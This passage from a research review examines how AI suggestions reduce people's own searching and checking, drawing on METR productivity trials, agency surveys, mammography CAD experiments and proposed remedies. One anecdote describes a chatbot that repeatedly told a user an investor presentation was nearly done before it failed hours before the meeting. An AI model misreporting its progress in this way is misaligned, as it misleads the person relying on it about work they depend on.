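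Nobody does the same task for the first time both with AI and without it, so the developers had no direct experience to correct that imagined 149 minutes. Reviewers who judge a search for unmarked items have the same difficulty. They also have no count of what they missed, while the developers could at least time their work.

Ease may explain part of the developers' mistake about speed. One told the researchers that working with AI "felt like less effort", and another admitted to not really thinking about some of the problems. A third noticed no difference in effort. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, the code editor with AI features that most of them had used. Becker and colleagues thought a mistaken belief about speed was unlikely to be the only reason. Waiting for the AI is a less promising explanation for the mistake, because it took up only about 4% of developers'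 time. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Nate Rush, one of the researchers, acknowledged to Davison that the trial did not fully explain the gap.

The slowdown is out of date. In a February update, METR (2026) reported results from a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

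METR considered even these figures weak evidence, and thought the true saving was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the experiment missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put more people off.

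The returning developers' 18% is close to the 20% they and their colleagues had believed a year earlier, probably because the tools had improved rather than the developers' judgement. A self-report can come to agree with a measurement because the thing being measured has changed, so researchers need to retest people's judgement whenever the tools change, ideally including tasks where AI is unhelpful.

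Giving everyone the same task avoids the problem of task choice. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, asked people to make a program for training AI run faster. Those randomly assigned to a newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with an older one, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight. This is good evidence that newer models help people work faster. But everyone had AI, so the pilot has no unassisted baseline to check people's impressions against.

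Answers also depend heavily on the question. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly software engineers, researchers and academics. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. For questions about the value of their work, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

Both kinds of answer could be right. METR suggested that people use AI for tasks that would not otherwise be worth their time, such as building an interactive display of their data. Building the display by hand might have taken days, so AI saves a lot of time, but the project hardly needed the display. Similarly, an annotator who finishes a note in half the time is twice as fast, but can't infer from this that the labels are better.

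METR also had reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed on two or more questions that AI had increased the value of their work at least tenfold. The researchers could look at public work by two of them, and judged that both had overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people they emailed had replied, so the respondents may have been unusually interested in AI.

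People may also judge their own part correctly and overlook costs that fall on others. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes a survey in which most developers felt that AI had boosted their work, while records showed that colleagues were taking much longer to review it. By May 2026, records on 22,000 developers showed that individual gains had persisted, but review times and bugs per developer had grown several times faster. These records can't establish that AI was the cause. (The review also describes METR's estimate for its original developers as essentially unchanged, when it had gone from 19% slower to 18% faster, so its summaries need some caution.)

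None of this work measured initiative. The 2025 trial shows that people can be wrong about AI's effect on their own work even when they are asked about the same thing that is measured, so it is reasonable to doubt clinicians or radiologists who feel that they search as well as ever. The trial doesn't show how wrong they are, because it measured time rather than recall, and results from 16 programmers in early 2025 can't establish how today's reviewers would judge what they miss.

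### Feeling more capable

People may also report greater agency because AI has changed how they see themselves, rather than how they do a particular task. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, most of whom used chatbots every day. The researchers, from Google and the research firm Gemic, collected video diaries in the spring of 2025 and then interviewed people at home or at work for about two hours each.

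The most common experience was a stronger sense of agency, which Beacock and colleagues defined as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world. That definition covers much more than adding an item without a prompt. Some people felt better able to finish tasks or organise their thoughts, and others felt that they managed their emotions or relationships better. Fewer felt more able to deal with complicated institutions. One father, for example, had learned enough about autism services to judge the clinicians treating his son.

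Even serious errors rarely changed people's minds. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her in more important ways, including leaving a religious cult. That may be a sensible choice, but if such an obvious failure doesn't lower someone's opinion of working with AI, an unmarked phrase they never notice won't either.

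Many participants worried about becoming dependent on AI, and one, Travis, feared "getting dumb" after being tempted to ask a chatbot for a simple sum. People whose lives were unpredictable or who had little support reported the largest gains in how capable they felt, while some with stable lives and firm confidence in themselves reported none. How much agency people report may therefore depend on their circumstances as much as on what they do with AI.

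Some participants reported outcomes that others could verify, such as higher pay or a repaired door. But the study didn't compare them with similar people who didn't use AI, so it can't show that AI caused these outcomes. Beacock and colleagues acknowledged this, and warned that some of the gains might be illusory or might weaken people's abilities later on. They had also deliberately recruited keen users, who may be more enthusiastic than people whose employer tells them to review an AI's output.

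The study is most useful for showing that people can truthfully report more agency even as they take less initiative. Valerie, who worked in budgeting in Singapore, used the time that AI saved her to take two-hour lunches with colleagues instead of rushing back to her desk. She counted the freedom to spend her day as she liked as a gain. A reviewer who stopped searching early to have more free time could truthfully report more control over the working day, but would miss more of the items that the AI hadn't suggested.

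## Ways of giving suggestions that keep people searching

People can feel that they are searching well while they find less, so reviewers' opinions are a poor guide to whether a remedy works. A better test is whether the remedy raises the share of unsuggested items people find towards the share the same people would find without suggestions. Few studies have tested this. Most compared two ways of showing suggestions or counted everything people found, and a remedy can do well on either measure even if people search no harder than before.

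### Working first and seeing suggestions afterwards

The most obvious remedy is to hide the suggestions until people have finished their own search. During that search, no marks attract the eye or make the page look complete. The items the software will suggest are also still there to find, so real items don't seem rare. If people search as they would alone and keep what they find, their unsuggested recall can't fall below the baseline.

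In the invented document from earlier, the software suggests 75 of the 100 items. The reviewer working alone finds 84, including 18 of the 25 that the software misses. If they then see the suggestions and end up with 74 of the 75 suggested items, their total is 92, compared with 88 when the suggestions were there from the start.

The drawback of this method is that it saves no searching time, because the reviewer still has to do the full search, and checking the suggestions adds a little more time. The software can limit the extra work by showing only what the reviewer hasn't already found. In the example, that leaves nine correct suggestions, which would take less than four minutes to check at 25 seconds each. Levy and colleagues proposed holding back the boxes in this way, and Tufano and colleagues recommended it for code review, but neither team tested it.

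People may also search less carefully at first because they know help is coming. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, looked for this effect in 52 volunteers without medical training. The volunteers searched 100 artificial images for clusters of tiny calcium deposits, with and without CAD. In the CAD condition, they searched unaided before the marks appeared. Eye tracking showed that they covered significantly less of the image in that first search than when no CAD was coming. But their sensitivity to the targets that CAD left unmarked did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.382).

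This is the most relevant test of showing marks later, because it compares how well people find the same unmarked targets with and without assistance. The result is encouraging, although the published test statistic may be consistent with a loss of up to about 0.4 standard deviations. Nobody in the experiment saw the marks from the start, so it can't show that waiting was better than showing them immediately.

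Alberdi and colleagues' results are less encouraging. Their readers were supposed to examine the films before looking at the CAD printout, but they still missed more of the cancers CAD hadn't marked than readers without CAD did. Some may have noticed a cancer and dropped it when they saw no mark. Showing suggestions later protects the search, but people can still discard what they found, so it would help to record their findings before they see any suggestions and to ask for a reason if they later delete one.

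Psychologists at the University of Warwick compared showing suggestions alongside a mammogram with showing them after people had given a first answer. Twenty volunteers searched images much like those in Kunar and colleagues' earlier experiments, with a cancer in one image in ten. In one session, the suggestions appeared with the image as red boxes. In the other, the volunteers answered without the boxes, then saw them and answered again. They missed 29% of cancers when the boxes were there from the start and 21% when the boxes came afterwards, with no significant difference in false alarms.

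However, there was no significant improvement on images without a box (p = 0.14). The gain came from images with a box in the wrong place, and people may not have actually found more cancers in them. They only had to say whether an image contained a cancer, not where it was, so someone who believed a misplaced box and changed their answer to yes would be marked correct without having seen the cancer. The researchers thought that people had probably trusted the boxes like this, since the second look took only about half a second.

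Late boxes also made people miss more of the correctly boxed cancers (11% compared with 6%), perhaps because people were reluctant to change their first answer. Correctly boxed cancers made up three fifths of the total. If the overall figures weight the three kinds of image equally, as such analyses usually do, late boxes reduced the share of cancers missed in the actual mix only from about 20% to 17%.

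Showing people a language model's answers later has so far been used more than it has been tested as a remedy. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at the language-learning company Duolingo to label short sentences by who might say them, such as a parent, a child or a vegetarian. Annotators made their own decisions before seeing a model's answers because the researchers were worried about the anchoring that Choi's and Schroeder's teams had reported. A senior expert then checked random samples and some of the cases where the model and the annotator disagreed.

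The project shows why the model's answers are still useful. In an earlier round of routine labelling, annotators were usually right when they applied a label, but they often applied it to only about half of the sentences that needed it. This figure probably exaggerates the problem, because Gao and colleagues calculated it from a sample with extra disagreements between annotators and the model, and they had revised the guidelines since the earlier round. Nobody labelled the same sentences with the model's answers visible from the start, so the project can't show whether showing them later helped. Annotators also answered the same questions about every sentence, which requires less initiative than searching a long document.

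For routine work, Duolingo now uses a model with instructions based on the revised guidelines. With the model, a job that used to take about two weeks takes three hours. A company can more easily get independent human judgement for a limited set of reference labels than for everything it produces.

### Warnings

A warning takes almost no effort to add, so it would be a good remedy if it worked. The Warwick group tested warnings in three experiments with 40 volunteers each. Half read about the benefits of the boxes and half about their drawbacks.

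In the first experiment, the researchers warned people that using the boxes incorrectly could cause them to miss a cancer. This warning made no difference to misses or false alarms. In the second, the researchers warned people that the boxes were often wrong and told them to ignore the boxes. This group missed fewer cancers outside a misplaced box and raised fewer false alarms than people encouraged to use the boxes. Both groups did equally well on correctly boxed cancers, presumably because a red box is hard to ignore.

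Half of the images in the second experiment contained a cancer. When the researchers repeated the strong warning with cancers in only a tenth of the images, false alarms fell again but misses did not.

Neither test of the strong warning showed that it helped people find cancers on images without a box. In the second experiment, people who got the warning answered slightly faster on average than the others (1.6 seconds compared with 1.7), so there is no sign that it made them search for longer. Nobody worked without boxes, so it is impossible to say how much of the loss remained. The difference between the groups could have come as much from encouraging one group to rely on the boxes as from warning the other.

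Few organisations would tell staff to ignore software they had bought, so a more practical warning might give the software's actual coverage and the kinds of item it tends to miss. In the stopping model, knowing the true coverage was enough to keep the reviewer searching, but it may not be enough for real reviewers. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants knew that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, and they still resolved fewer than half of the hidden defects.

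### What the marks look like

A plain box shows only where the software found something suspicious. Graded marks also show how suspicious it was, and a few faint marks might remind people that the software's findings are uncertain.

Psychologists tested graded marks in three small laboratory experiments, each with 12 to 15 volunteers. People saw six patches of coloured dots, picked the one most likely to be a target, and rated how sure they were. Simulated software either marked the patches above a threshold or graded its marks, colouring every mark by how likely its patch was to be a target. People distinguished targets from other patches somewhat better with graded marks, although the advantage was weak in the second experiment. In the third, grading only the marks above the threshold worked nearly as well as grading all of them.

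These experiments measured how well people combined the software's opinion with their own, not how well they found what it missed. The screen showed only six patches, so there was little to search, and in the fully graded version every patch was marked. Grades may not help in practice either. The confidence flags in Levy and colleagues' study had no visible effect, and low scores seem to have reassured the radiologists in Taib and colleagues' study.

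In four further experiments, the Warwick group replaced the marks with a short message beside the mammogram. The 152 students each looked at 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer. Some students saw a message only when the software suspected cancer. Others saw one with every image, including "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" when the software had not flagged anything. The students who saw a message every time missed more cancers overall, and the gap in misses between flagged and unflagged cancers was wider. The version with the fewest misses showed "Cancer Present" beside flagged images and nothing beside the others.

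This suggests that software should leave an image blank if it has found nothing, since people may take an explicit all-clear as a reason to stop looking. It also suggests that bright boxes are not the only reason people miss cancers, because in three of the four experiments people still missed more of the unflagged cancers than the flagged ones. In the fourth, they missed more of the flagged ones, which the researchers couldn't explain. The experiments had no comparison group without messages, so the wider gap shows that one kind of message was worse than the other, but not how close either came to the unassisted baseline.

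### Suggestions on request

Software can also show its findings only when the person asks about a particular place. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* describes a workstation where readers click on a spot that looks suspicious. If the software has also found something there, an outline of the finding and a malignancy score appear. If not, nothing happens. Readers cannot display all the marks at once.

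Four radiologists and five other readers examined 120 cases with and without this help. In 40 of the cases, radiologists had missed a cancer at the original screening. With the help, average sensitivity at low false-alarm rates rose from 25.1% to 34.8% (p = 0.012), and reading time hardly changed, at 85 and 86 seconds per case. The radiologists improved less than the other readers, from 24.9% to 29.3%, and one of them did worse.

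It is unclear whether readers found more of the cancers the software missed, because the researchers did not report results separately for those 7 of the 40. They acknowledged that the system can't prevent oversights, because readers won't click on something they haven't noticed. On average, readers neither clicked on nor reported 5 of the software's 41 correct marks, which ordinary boxes would have pointed out.

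Suggestions on request are meant to help with the decision and leave the search to the person. In Stage 1 of Levy and colleagues' study, which worked in a similar way, people kept choosing phrases at least as readily as before. But if a click brings up nothing, a reader might dismiss a cancer they had correctly noticed. People can also defeat the purpose by clicking almost everywhere. One reader queried 500 of the software's 587 marks, which is close to displaying them all.

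In another Warwick experiment, volunteers gave their own answer and could then choose to see the boxes, which they did for only 34% of images. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically, but they also raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%). Making the boxes optional did not significantly change the miss rate on images with a cancer but no box, where people had to find the cancer themselves.

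### Suggesting more

Another approach is to leave less for people to find. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) had 78 professional annotators spend a total of more than 3,466 hours marking faces in videos for blurring. A face left visible in even one frame can identify someone, so recall matters more than precision.

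The researchers divided the annotators into three groups of 26, and all of them worked on the same 24 half-minute videos. One group had no AI. Another had a "restrained" AI that suggested only faces detected with high confidence. The third had a "zealous" AI that also suggested low-confidence ones, after removing duplicates and marks that lasted only a few frames. F1 in the table combines precision and recall into one score.

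| | No AI | Restrained AI | Zealous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per video | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| F1 of the AI alone | – | 93.4% | 90.9% |
| F1 of the final result | 94.5% | 96.9% | 96.8% |

The group with the zealous AI was the fastest and had significantly higher recall than the group with the restrained AI. The extra false suggestions added little work because annotators could delete a false face from the whole video with two clicks, whereas adding a missing one meant drawing a box and adjusting it over many frames. False suggestions can be much more burdensome in other tasks, as they were for South and colleagues' annotators.

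This is a good way to improve the result where false suggestions are easy to reject, but it doesn't necessarily get people searching for themselves again. Suppose that software that suggests more items raises coverage in the invented document from 75% to 90%. The reviewer keeps 89 of the 90 suggested items and finds only 4 of the other 10. Total recall rises from 88% to 93%, but recall of the unsuggested items falls from 56% to 40%. Xu and colleagues did not report how many faces the annotators found that each AI had missed, so we can't tell from their results whether something similar happened.

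The researchers then took the AI away and had everyone annotate another 12 videos by hand. People who had used the zealous AI were about as fast as those who had never had one. People who had used the restrained AI were slower than both and had lower recall than the zealous group. Xu and colleagues suggested that two or three weeks of incomplete suggestions had taught the restrained group to accept incomplete work, which would mean that suggestions can lower people's standards even after the AI is gone.

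The result may have other explanations, because the two AIs used different software to follow faces from frame to frame, and the researchers had designed only the zealous one with annotators in mind. They also reported no significant difference in recall between the restrained group and the people who had never used AI, so it isn't clear that the restrained AI made anyone less thorough than they would have been without it.

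### Planted omissions and accountability

Other remedies are still mainly proposals. An organisation could delete a few correct suggestions, see whether reviewers find those items, and tell them about any they miss. Reviewers rarely learn what they have overlooked, so this feedback would give them a reason to doubt a page that looks complete.

Planted omissions should matter most where unmarked items are rare. In the earlier mammography example, software marks nine of the ten cancers in every 1,000 images. Withholding one of those marks would double the number of unmarked cancers readers encounter. Readers would have to see the withheld mark before their final decision, so that no patient is worse off.

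There is only indirect evidence that leaving out some correct suggestions, and giving people feedback on those omissions, would keep them searching. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues' experiments on probe trials, adding extra displays with a target made people miss fewer rare targets. Deleting suggestions without giving feedback doesn't seem to be enough, since Levy and colleagues' Weakened group did worse on the phrases whose correct labels the researchers had deleted. But feedback could also make people more reluctant to report a target. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, rarity increased this reluctance more when people learned after every trial whether they were right, perhaps because they were repeatedly told that there had been nothing to find. Giving feedback only on the deliberate omissions might avoid this problem, but that would need testing.

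There is even less direct evidence for accountability. Xu and colleagues did not test it, but they saw what can happen without it. They paid a flat hourly rate with no reward for quality, and had to reject all the work of one experienced annotator in the group without AI. In the other two groups, the AI's suggestions were good enough that the researchers couldn't tell whether people who left its marks alone were satisfied with them or not trying.

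Holding people responsible for total recall would do little to make them search for themselves. If the software suggests 95% of the correct items, someone who accepts all of those and never searches still scores 95%. A reward would have to depend on finding items the software missed. It would also have to count false additions against people, or they would add every doubtful item to be safe. The small accuracy bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment had no clear effect, so a token reward may not be enough.

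### Measuring reviewers by withholding suggestions

An organisation can test which remedy suits its own reviewers by withholding suggestions from a sample of their work and seeing what they find. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, made a similar comparison using AI-generated video advertisements. AI judges flagged possible faults, such as a product with the wrong shape, and human reviewers accepted or rejected each flag and added faults of their own. On 60 advertisements, reviewers who saw the flags marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers who later watched the same advertisements without flags marked 26% on average. The median review took 4.1 minutes with flags and 2.9 without.

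The flags led people to mark more scenes, but nobody had established which of those scenes were faulty. The researchers had tuned the product judge to miss as few faults as possible, and on other advertisements only 46% of its flags were right. Some of the extra marks must be real faults that people would have overlooked, and others may be false flags they accepted. The percentages also combine flagged and unflagged scenes, so they don't show whether people found fewer of the faults the judge had missed.

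The study also shows how an unassisted sample can be an unreliable baseline. One reviewer watched the advertisements with and without flags, two weeks apart. Without flags, this person marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 advertisements but 12% in the last 20, while the median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. A baseline from someone who is bored or in a hurry makes suggestions look better than they are. Scattering the unassisted items through ordinary work is safer than saving them all for one session.

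In a thorough audit, the organisation would hide every suggestion on a few randomly chosen documents, though the software would still process them. Experts who had not seen the suggestions would list the real items in these documents and in a random sample of ordinary ones. The organisation could then identify the items the software missed and compare how many of them people found with and without suggestions. Reviewers would see the hidden suggestions once they had finished, so the final result would not suffer. If suggestions normally halve the time a document takes, hiding them on one document in twenty would add about 5% to the total reviewing time.

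Compiling the expert lists takes a lot of work. An easier method is to hide a few correct suggestions at random in documents that are otherwise marked as usual, hide every suggestion in others, and compare how often people find the same kinds of item in each. An expert only has to confirm that the hidden suggestions were right. The comparison shows how much the visible suggestions reduce people's searching. It doesn't show how much is missing from the finished documents, because the items the software can find may be easier than the ones it misses.

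Suppose reviewers find 120 of 200 hidden items (60%) when the rest of the page is marked and 160 of 200 (80%) when it isn't. The estimated loss is 20 points, plus or minus about 9 points at 95% confidence if each item counts as an independent test. With only 20 items in each condition, the margin would be about 28 points, far too wide to judge one person's work. Pooled results from many reviewers would be more useful for choosing between remedies. For example, the organisation could choose at random whether to show the remaining boxes from the start or after a first pass, and see which timing brings people closer to finding 80% of the hidden items.
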